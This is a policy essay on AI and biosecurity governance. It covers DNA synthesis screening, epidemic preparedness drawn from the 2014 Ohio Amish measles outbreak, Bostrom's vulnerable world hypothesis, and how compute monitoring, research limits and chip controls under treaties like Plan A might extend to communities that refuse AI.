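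Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require DNA makers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that such rules have unusually broad support, from both parties and the industry, but that Congress is gridlocked. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts under way. Hopkins expects an American requirement to spread abroad even without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet it to sell in the United States.

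The present system for screening DNA orders has serious gaps. In a test approved by the FBI, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered harmless pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. If companies don't share information about their orders, each can receive a request that looks innocent even though the combined orders would look suspicious. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop machine and make DNA itself, which would avoid screening unless the machine had it built in.

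AI creates another gap because it can design molecules that work like known toxins without closely resembling them. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that standard screening software had missed many such designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve as the threat does, but somebody has to keep finding and closing the gaps. Screening also doesn't help against a pathogen that an attacker takes from nature or steals from a laboratory.

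An Amish family would bear no burden. The closest thing to an exception is the Clinic for Special Children in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, which treats inherited disorders common among Amish and Mennonite children and runs its own genetic tests. A laboratory like that buys synthetic DNA and would have to identify itself to the supplier, but would not have to identify its patients.

### Repairing software and preparing for epidemics

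All the measures so far are meant to keep attackers from getting something they need. The purpose of defenses is to limit the damage when some attackers get it anyway.

The most direct defense against hacking is to find and fix flaws before criminals use them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, helped stop an attempt to exploit one. The US defense research agency DARPA is funding work to automatically translate old programs into a programming language that rules out a common kind of memory error. Hospitals can also keep backups offline and divide their networks into sections, so that an intruder who gets into the billing office's system can't shut down the operating rooms.

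A settlement without computers has no software to repair, but its members still benefit from repairs elsewhere because the hospitals they use and the dairies that buy their milk run on software. A rural clinic might have to replace a scanner whose maker no longer issues updates, which could cost far more than any of the duties under a chip treaty.

Preparing for an epidemic involves everyone, since anyone can catch and spread a disease. Health officials can monitor a whole city without identifying anyone by testing its sewage for traces of a virus. An Amish farm with a septic tank sends nothing to the treatment plant, so officials would probably learn of an outbreak there only when someone saw a doctor. To find it sooner, they would have to ask families to report illness or take tests.

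Protective equipment requires less of communities that refuse AI. A reusable respirator works without electricity and costs around $30, so equipping a settlement of 300 people would cost about $9,000. The government could store the respirators nearby and hand them out in an emergency. Vaccines protect better against a known disease, but people have to accept them in advance or soon after an outbreak begins.

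Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well these preparations would work against an attack planned with AI. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Yet far less money goes into preparation than into AI. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint fund for societal resilience, for example, has $2 million.

### The measles outbreak among the Ohio Amish

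In 2014 two unvaccinated Amish men returned to Ohio from the Philippines, where measles was spreading. Doctors first mistook their illness for dengue fever, which gave the virus time to spread. Officials counted 383 cases in nine counties between March and July. The standard account is *A Measles Outbreak in an Underimmunized Amish Community in Ohio* (2016), by Paul Gastañaduy and colleagues.

About 89 percent of the patients were unvaccinated, and 99 percent were Amish. In affected Amish households, 14 percent of people had received at least one dose of the vaccine, compared with more than 88 percent of other Ohioans. Amish teaching doesn't forbid vaccination, but many parents worried about side effects or saw little need for it.

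A simple formula shows why the difference mattered. If each patient would infect *R* other people in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds:

1 − 1 / *R*

For measles, *R* is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so about 92 to 94 percent of people need to be immune. The general population was close to that level, but the affected households were far below it. A new virus with an *R* of 3 would require 67 percent to be immune, but nobody would be immune at the start of an epidemic, whether or not they had refused vaccines.

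Health workers isolated the sick, asked exposed people without immunity to stay home, and vaccinated more than 10,000 people. The outbreak ended after infecting only about 1 percent of the settlement's roughly 32,600 Amish residents. To stop it, officials needed families to tell them who was sick and whom they had met, but they didn't need cameras or phone records.

Quarantine was still a burden on those families. Measles can take up to three weeks to appear, so a household could be kept away from work, the market and one or two church services. Thousands of people also had to decide quickly about a vaccine that many had avoided. The health departments offered it free and did not force it on anyone, which gave people more reason to cooperate.

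Other governments have used compulsion. New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019 and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. A federal appeals court sided with the state, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to reconsider. If somebody released an engineered virus, officials would be under much greater pressure to compel people, and a community that had refused AI could be placed under orders because of what a stranger had done with it. Plans made beforehand with local ministers and midwives would help more in such a community than a state order.

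### Whether defenses can overtake old models

One hopeful argument about released models depends on the ban. If nobody may train anything more capable, attackers would be limited to the models already in circulation while software got safer, vaccines improved and DNA screening became more thorough. After enough years, an old model might be about as dangerous as an old computer virus that every machine can block.

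The argument works best for hacking. A software company can run the same open model that criminals use and repair the flaws it finds before selling the product. Each repair lasts, so the same model should find fewer new flaws over time if the program doesn't change. But real programs change, and many organizations take months to install repairs.

A larger difficulty is that people keep finding better ways to use old models. They connect a model to search engines and other programs, let it check its own work, give it more time, or train it a little further on a particular task. Bengio and colleagues say that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Most of the techniques that Tom Davidson and colleagues studied in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) raised test scores more than a fivefold increase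 in training computation would have, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

Applied to gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fivefold gain would be like having a model trained with:

5 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 25 times the ceiling on new training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. One percent of the original training is 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the treaty's limit on further training of an old model. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about three months. The comparison is rough, because a technique may help with some tasks and not others, and newer models already include many of these improvements.

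The treaty's limits on research should slow the discovery of such techniques but are unlikely to stop it completely. A large laboratory needs staff and chips to design a new training method, but a hobbyist can find better instructions for an old model in an afternoon and post them online. The number of available models could also grow, because the treaty would permit small new ones and thieves might release a closed one.

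Under MIRI's treaty, attackers and defenders would both have roughly the AI that existed when the ban began. Under Plan A, supervised companies would keep building stronger models while the public's copies aged, so defenders could have much better tools than attackers. But a thief who stole one of the stronger models would wipe out years of that lead. Greenblatt thinks far more advanced defenses, perhaps developed by much more capable AI, could eventually remove the biological danger.

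In biology, the threat can also grow while the stock of models stays fixed, because laboratory equipment gets cheaper and easier to use every year, with or without better AI. Defenses could still keep ahead, but they would have to outpace everything attackers can buy as well as the models they download. A ban makes the defenders' task easier, but they would still have to do it, because it would be unwise to count on released models becoming harmless by themselves.

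### Watching people

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets out the case for watching people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. People have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to caution.

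In his best-known thought experiment, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort can produce. If they were this easy to make, almost everyone would still refuse, but among billions of people, a few would use them out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort money, and they would start destroying cities.

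Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest problems of cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade.

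He considers four solutions: holding back the dangerous technology, changing human motives so that nobody would use it, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing strong global governance. Holding back the technology comes too late if the tools are already common. Changing motives would have to work on almost everyone alive. For a danger that one individual can cause, that leaves policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds.

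Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon." Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings as they arrive. If the AI flags something suspicious, a human officer looks at the feed and decides what to do. The system blurs intimate images, and others monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom warns that such a system could entrench a tyranny, but he argues that its ability to prevent catastrophe is one reason in favor of it, which people would have to weigh against other considerations.

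Exempting the Amish from wearing tags would defeat the purpose, because somebody planning an attack could move to an Amish farm or pretend to have joined the church. In Bostrom's imagined world, a settlement that had never owned a computer would have to accept cameras, a way to charge them and a network to carry the pictures. No community could avoid being watched by giving up the technology, because the officers would be looking for intentions and ordinary household objects.

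So it matters whether released models have put the world in this position. That would require both that the means be common and that a single use, or the expected number of uses, be devastating.

Hacking nearly meets the first condition, since a criminal needs only a computer, a model and some skill. It seems much less likely to meet the second. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people and cost billions, but operators can disconnect systems, restore backups and repair the flaw. Alexander argues that governments would act long before hacking made the internet unusable.

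Biology could meet the second condition, but Bostrom's threshold is very high. Even the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people, or less than 3 percent of the world's population, fell short of it. A released model might help cause a disaster far smaller than his definition requires, and frightened voters would still demand surveillance.

Biology does not currently meet the first condition. An attacker needs DNA or a natural sample, laboratory equipment, a place to work, and skill gained through practice. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only about 5 percent of novices with AI completed the three central tasks, even though the laboratory was equipped for them. A trained biologist already has most of what an attacker needs, and there is little evidence on how much AI helps such people. But there are far fewer trained biologists than computer owners, and most work around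 colleagues, suppliers and safety officers.

Some invented numbers show how much this difference matters. Suppose 10 million people could cause a catastrophe and one in a million of them tries each year, for a total of ten attempts a year. Police who stopped 99 percent of the attempts would still miss one every ten years on average. To reduce that to one every 200 years, they would have to stop 1,999 of every 2,000, which is hard to imagine without something like Bostrom's tags.

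Now suppose that controls on DNA and equipment cut the number of people able to cause a catastrophe to 10,000, and that these people are no more likely to try than anyone else. There would be one attempt per century. If police stopped only half of the attempts, there would be one catastrophe every 200 years. Ordinary detective work, with informants, tips from suppliers and search warrants, might achieve that.

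Real attackers might be more determined than the calculation assumes, and skilled people are harder to stop. The calculation is still a reason to fund DNA screening before anyone proposes surveillance inside people's homes. On the published evidence, released models have not created the world Bostrom describes. They have lowered some barriers, and those that remain are mostly physical.

Those barriers could fall too. If a cheap machine could one day turn a downloaded file into a working virus with little help from its owner, the number of people able to make one would jump from thousands to millions. But somebody would have to make and sell the machine, so governments could license its makers, require built-in screening and keep track of the buyers, while leaving alone a farm that had never bought one. They would have to do this before the machines became widespread.

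## Whether the monitoring would stay limited

A registry of chip factories and data centers would give governments new powers, which later governments might use against people the original rules did not cover. Better technology could also make the original limits less effective, until governments had to choose between monitoring more people and giving up the ban.

### The case that it would stay within the chip industry

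Scott Alexander wrote *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* for readers who had called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. He distinguishes a rule's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. A cocaine ban directly keeps people from getting cocaine, but enforcing it led to drug raids, stop-and-frisk searches and Mexican cartels. He expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent, and he sees no reason for chip factory inspections to have side effects like the drug war's.

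Alexander's preferred comparison is the regulation of Xanax. The medicine is still cheap, at $14 for a month's supply, though the rules annoy doctors and patients with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. The government enforced the rules with powers it already had, and Alexander says they did not turn the country into a surveillance state.

He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is. His first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile. A chip expert told him 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable gave 60th to 97th. All four estimates have the burden on the industry rising a lot, but nobody has measured it.

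Alexander lists three ways Plan A would reduce freedom: stricter regulation of chip companies, a temporary tax on consumer devices, and the end of new open-weight models. He calls these substantial but says that none involves a surveillance state. He adds that the export rules of January 2026 already contain much of what people fear in Plan A, and that hardly anyone complained. The lack of complaints suggests that the burden is light, but also that governments can add chip rules without much public debate, which is part of what the critics worry about.

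His argument works when a product comes from a few known producers. A few registered factories make Xanax, so inspectors can start there. Cocaine comes from many hidden producers and passes through many hands, so the police search people. AI chips are now like Xanax, but if a gaming card could one day train a dangerous model, enforcing the AI ban would become more like enforcing the ban on cocaine.

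### How control of compute could entrench power

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post, quotes many of the critics and answers their objections. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' speech and limit government searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian." Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, objects to giving new institutions so much power before anyone has a clear view of the risks and the solutions.

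The post argues that comparisons with twentieth-century dictatorships are unreasonable. Free countries already restrict who may practice medicine and what people may build, and they imposed far harsher limits during the Covid pandemic. The post also argues that a government with no plan will still act in a crisis, with whatever bad tools it has. This is a good answer to the charge that Plan A is itself a dictatorship. It is a weaker guide to how officials would behave later, because most Covid restrictions ended within a few years and a chip registry might last for decades.

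Heim and colleagues, who favor governing compute, warn that whoever controls large concentrations of computing power may abuse that control, because computing power is an economic and political resource. Officials could become corrupt or seek more power, and companies could capture the agency that regulates them. For example, an official who approves chip sales might hold up an order from a cloud company that hosts opposition newspapers. A large AI company might lobby for inspections that cost $5 million a year, which it could easily afford but a new competitor could not.

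The power to switch chips off is easier to abuse than a registry. Under Plan A, data center chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reads Plan A as giving any of two to five powers a button that stops AI computing for everyone. He considers this a big improvement over buttons that would let a few powers cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves, since whoever stopped everyone's computing would suffer too. But software that can halt one data center's chips can also be used selectively unless engineers design it to prevent that.

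Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their treaty, including those that concentrate chips in known places and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because, if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history with little public oversight.

That answer persuades only people who think superintelligence is fairly close. Buterin says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI will remain an ordinary technology, and would lean toward Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, but he is confident of neither. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make both more open to a slowdown. The post's author likes the idea but doubts that people would keep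 the agreement, because they have crossed earlier red lines without stopping.

### Restrictions on research

The treaty's limits on research are the part that depends least on hardware. They would cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- methods for training across scattered sites or for evading the treaty's limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
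- faster or more efficient chip designs

Officials would class each activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that researchers could do it under monitoring. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

The treaty's interviews and employment checks would cover people in neighboring fields as well as those who used to do restricted research. American and Chinese officials would carry out the interviews and checks, and might also place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Officials from the researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct.

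The number of people this covers depends on what officials count as a neighboring field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Around a million work for the most important hardware companies, and as many as tens of millions know the technical basics of AI.

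If two officers each spend four hours a year with each person, and an officer works 1,800 hours a year, interviewing 5,000 people would take about 22 officers, and interviewing 70,000 would take about 310. Interviewing 10 million would take about 44,000, more than the number of police officers in many countries. Interviewing 5,000 or 70,000 people would resemble the supervision of a profession, but interviewing 10 million would be mass surveillance of people who can program.

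Whistleblowers would supply the rest of the information. The treaty would protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum abroad. Nobody would be required to inform on a colleague. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but worry that this would look like paying citizens to betray their country.

Naam's concern about free speech is stronger here than it is for chip factories, because the treaty makes governments responsible for preventing people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, which limits speech. Interviews and employment checks are fairly ordinary professional regulation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, an international center gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, partly so that they would not sell their skills.

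American law has a disputed precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so whether the law is constitutional remains unsettled.

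The treaty's research rules would apply even in communities that have no duties under its rules on chips. For example, a retired mathematician in a village with no computers might work out by hand a training method that needs much less computing power. The treaty would not punish her for having the idea, and each government would set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but she could face a penalty for publishing the method.

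The treaty's thirty-day emergency procedure can also be used to change the definition of restricted research. Scher and colleagues expect that the definition might eventually include brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells. A neuroscientist who had never built an AI system could then have to explain her work to foreign officials.

Small projects are also the hardest to catch, because a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI. If a secret project like this succeeded, officials would be tempted to extend the interviews from the few thousand people at AI companies to anyone with the right training.

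### Taxes and limits on consumer devices

Plan A raises two possible measures in case production of phones and computers is on track to roughly double. One is cap-and-trade, in which governments limit the total computing power that manufacturers may sell and let them trade permits. The other is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, and then let companies sell as many as they like.

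Alexander expects the first measure to work like a tax that lasts until the redesigned chips are ready. If manufacturers paid it, customers would see only a higher price, and officials would not need to identify them.

Suppose the tax were 10 percent and the village of 600 people bought 150 phones a year at $300 each. The tax would cost the village $4,500 a year, or $7.50 per resident. The furniture factory would pay $12,000 in tax to replace its 60 graphics cards at $2,000 each. An off-grid settlement would buy none of these devices, but it might pay a few cents more to a vet or hospital that did.

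A tax on computing power would cost the village less than a tax on each device, because a cheap phone does far less computing than a gaming card. Lawmakers could also exempt basic phones, which would be useless for training AI.

Redesigned chips raise a harder problem because games and AI training use much of the same arithmetic, and engineers would have to block AI training without impairing games. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 by selling gaming cards that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had found ways around it on others.

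The kind of lock would matter even to people who never train a model. If the factory built a fixed limit into a phone's chip, the phone would do slightly less, but nobody could use the limit to control its owner. If officials could change the limit remotely, they would have remote access to every phone. A village that accepted a fixed limit would still have good reason to refuse one that officials could change.

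To address the same danger, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, so that home computers would not become dangerous. Ordinary devices might then improve more slowly, which a community with few devices would hardly notice.

### Why Plan A has an end date

The supporters of Plan A do not expect light monitoring to work forever. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, governments could take some cheap measures to slow the spread of dangerous capability to smaller computers, but stopping it completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy.

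The United States has roughly 4,000 colleges and 6,000 hospitals. If a cluster the size of a university's could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to treat thousands of these institutions and many private companies as possible sites. If a gaming card could later do the same, they would have to include homes as well.

Under Plan A, the US-Chinese deal would need to last only a decade or two. Around 2040 in the scenario, governments would hand the most dangerous decisions to AI they trusted, and would then no longer depend on a treaty that any hidden computer could break.

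Arms control agreements can end, which is another reason to hurry. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran held for about two years before the United States left it.

But 2040 is a goal in a story, not a legal deadline. If the safety work ran late, governments would have to choose between extending the monitoring to smaller computers and trusting AI they did not yet understand, and either choice could hurt a community that refuses AI.

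Plan A would also extend monitoring to factories before it ended. In the 2030s, AI would make factories so productive that someone might use them to build weapons as easily as medicines. Governments would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all the parties would watch closely. A settlement outside the zones might welcome this restriction, because it would keep the strangest new industries away from its land. A region that became a zone would have inspectors in its factories as well as its data centers.

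MIRI's treaty has no end date, and its conditions for lifting the ban, such as years of proven success in safety research, might never be met.

A longer ban needs slower progress. If training a dangerous model takes *D* operations with today's methods and a gaming card can do *W* operations in a year, the card stays too weak for *T* years only if the computation needed falls each year by a factor of less than:

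(*D* / *W*)^(1/*T*)

If *D* is 10²⁷ operations and *W* is 4 × 10²¹, the yearly factor must stay below 3.5 for a ban of ten years, 1.9 for twenty years and 1.3 for fifty years. If a dangerous model takes only 10²⁴ operations, the limits fall to 1.7, 1.3 and 1.1. These figures assume that gaming cards never improve. A ban that held progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the earlier guess for a strict ban that works well, would still fail within fifty years.

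A halt of decades therefore depends on nearly stopping progress in algorithms, so Scher's team accepts limits on research that it says are normally a bad idea. The team proposes supervising thousands of researchers to avoid monitoring hundreds of millions of computer owners. If the limits failed, the next step would be monitoring home computers, which the team rejects. It admits that world leaders might then have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement.

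The longer MIRI's treaty protects an abstaining community from superintelligence, the more likely it becomes that monitoring will reach the neighbors' computers.

### Closing down the chip supply chain

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, suggests avoiding much of this by getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in any chips that officials had missed.

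Banning all ownership of AI chips would simplify inspections, because any working AI data center would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to find out what its chips were computing. A country that broke the agreement would also take much longer to build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that without existing chips or a supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to create the necessary infrastructure.

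Buying the 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $600 billion at $30,000 each, before any payment for the factories or for lost business. The city hospital might lose the AI that reads the village's X-rays. Krueger thinks consumers would mainly give up AI itself, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. But the factories that make the most advanced AI chips also make processors for phones, so governments would have to keep some production lines open and inspect them.

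Krueger allows that officials might still have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, to make sure they did not start again in secret, though he says this would be nothing like mass surveillance. Gaming cards would remain unless governments banned them too. He accepts that his plan becomes less effective as chips spread and released models improve.

Scher and colleagues considered a ban on new AI chips but rejected it because they think governments can track chips well enough to keep the benefits of existing AI. The choice is easier for an off-grid settlement, which would lose almost none of those benefits under a ban and would have longer before anyone had a reason to search small computers. But it would probably find few allies among people who use AI every day.

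### Safeguards that could hold the limits

One way to keep the monitoring limited is to apply its duties only to listed hardware. The treaty's broad definition of AI chips helps officials catch evasion, but it also lets them stretch the rule to cover more hardware. With a public list of chip models, the furniture factory's owner could look up her graphics cards and see whether the duties applied to her. Officials could not extend her duties by reinterpreting a phrase. Lawmakers could still add models to the list, though, and smugglers would look for chips not yet on it.

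Another way to limit the monitoring is to collect only information that reveals no content. Heim and colleagues note that companies that rent out computing power already know which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Inspectors who saw only those figures could not read a villager's X-ray or her questions to a chatbot, though they would still know who was using the chips and could still switch the chips off. But they could not tell whether a permitted model was answering customers or helping to design its successor. If running existing models became dangerous in itself, governments would want to see the content too.

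Expiry dates would make lawmakers reconsider powers they granted in a hurry. The draft treaty's thirty-day limit on emergency changes is one example. Expiry dates work better for particular powers than for the ban as a whole, since a ban that lapsed by accident might start a race to build dangerous AI.

The Patriot Act suggests that expiry dates alone are weak protection. Congress passed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then extended them briefly before making 14 permanent. The other two lasted until 2020. A chip law could make renewal harder by requiring a public report on every inspection that found nothing.

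Courts can protect an individual household, though the treaty itself does not. The treaty's challenge inspections follow the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. When the US Senate approved that convention in 1997, it required officials to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if an American owner refuses a challenge inspection. If the Senate attached the same condition to an AI treaty, a rumor would not be enough to send inspectors into an Amish barn.

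But judges usually act only when somebody asks them to, and many Amish avoid lawsuits as a matter of faith. Judges may also defer to the government when the evidence is secret, and their rulings would not bind the police in China or any other country. Heim and colleagues recommend safeguards that include consumer advocates inside the regulating agency, public reports and independent inspectors general. A consumer advocate could take up a complaint for a family that would never sue.

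The most important protection for ordinary people is a hardware threshold below which no one may be inspected. As with the other duties, it should depend on what is at a site, not on who lives there. Officials often can't know how much hardware a building holds until they look, so they would need specific evidence that a site was above the threshold before entering. A large unexplained power draw might be enough, but owning a gaming computer would not be.

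A floor on how much computing power is subject to monitoring would prevent random searches of farms and homes. It would not stop a patient offender with a few chips, who would become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved. Governments would eventually have to lower the floor or accept that they could no longer enforce the ban on everyone. They could decide in advance which to do, and write into law that the floor never drops below the power of an ordinary home computer. A later government could repeal that law, but it would have to do so publicly before inspecting people's homes.
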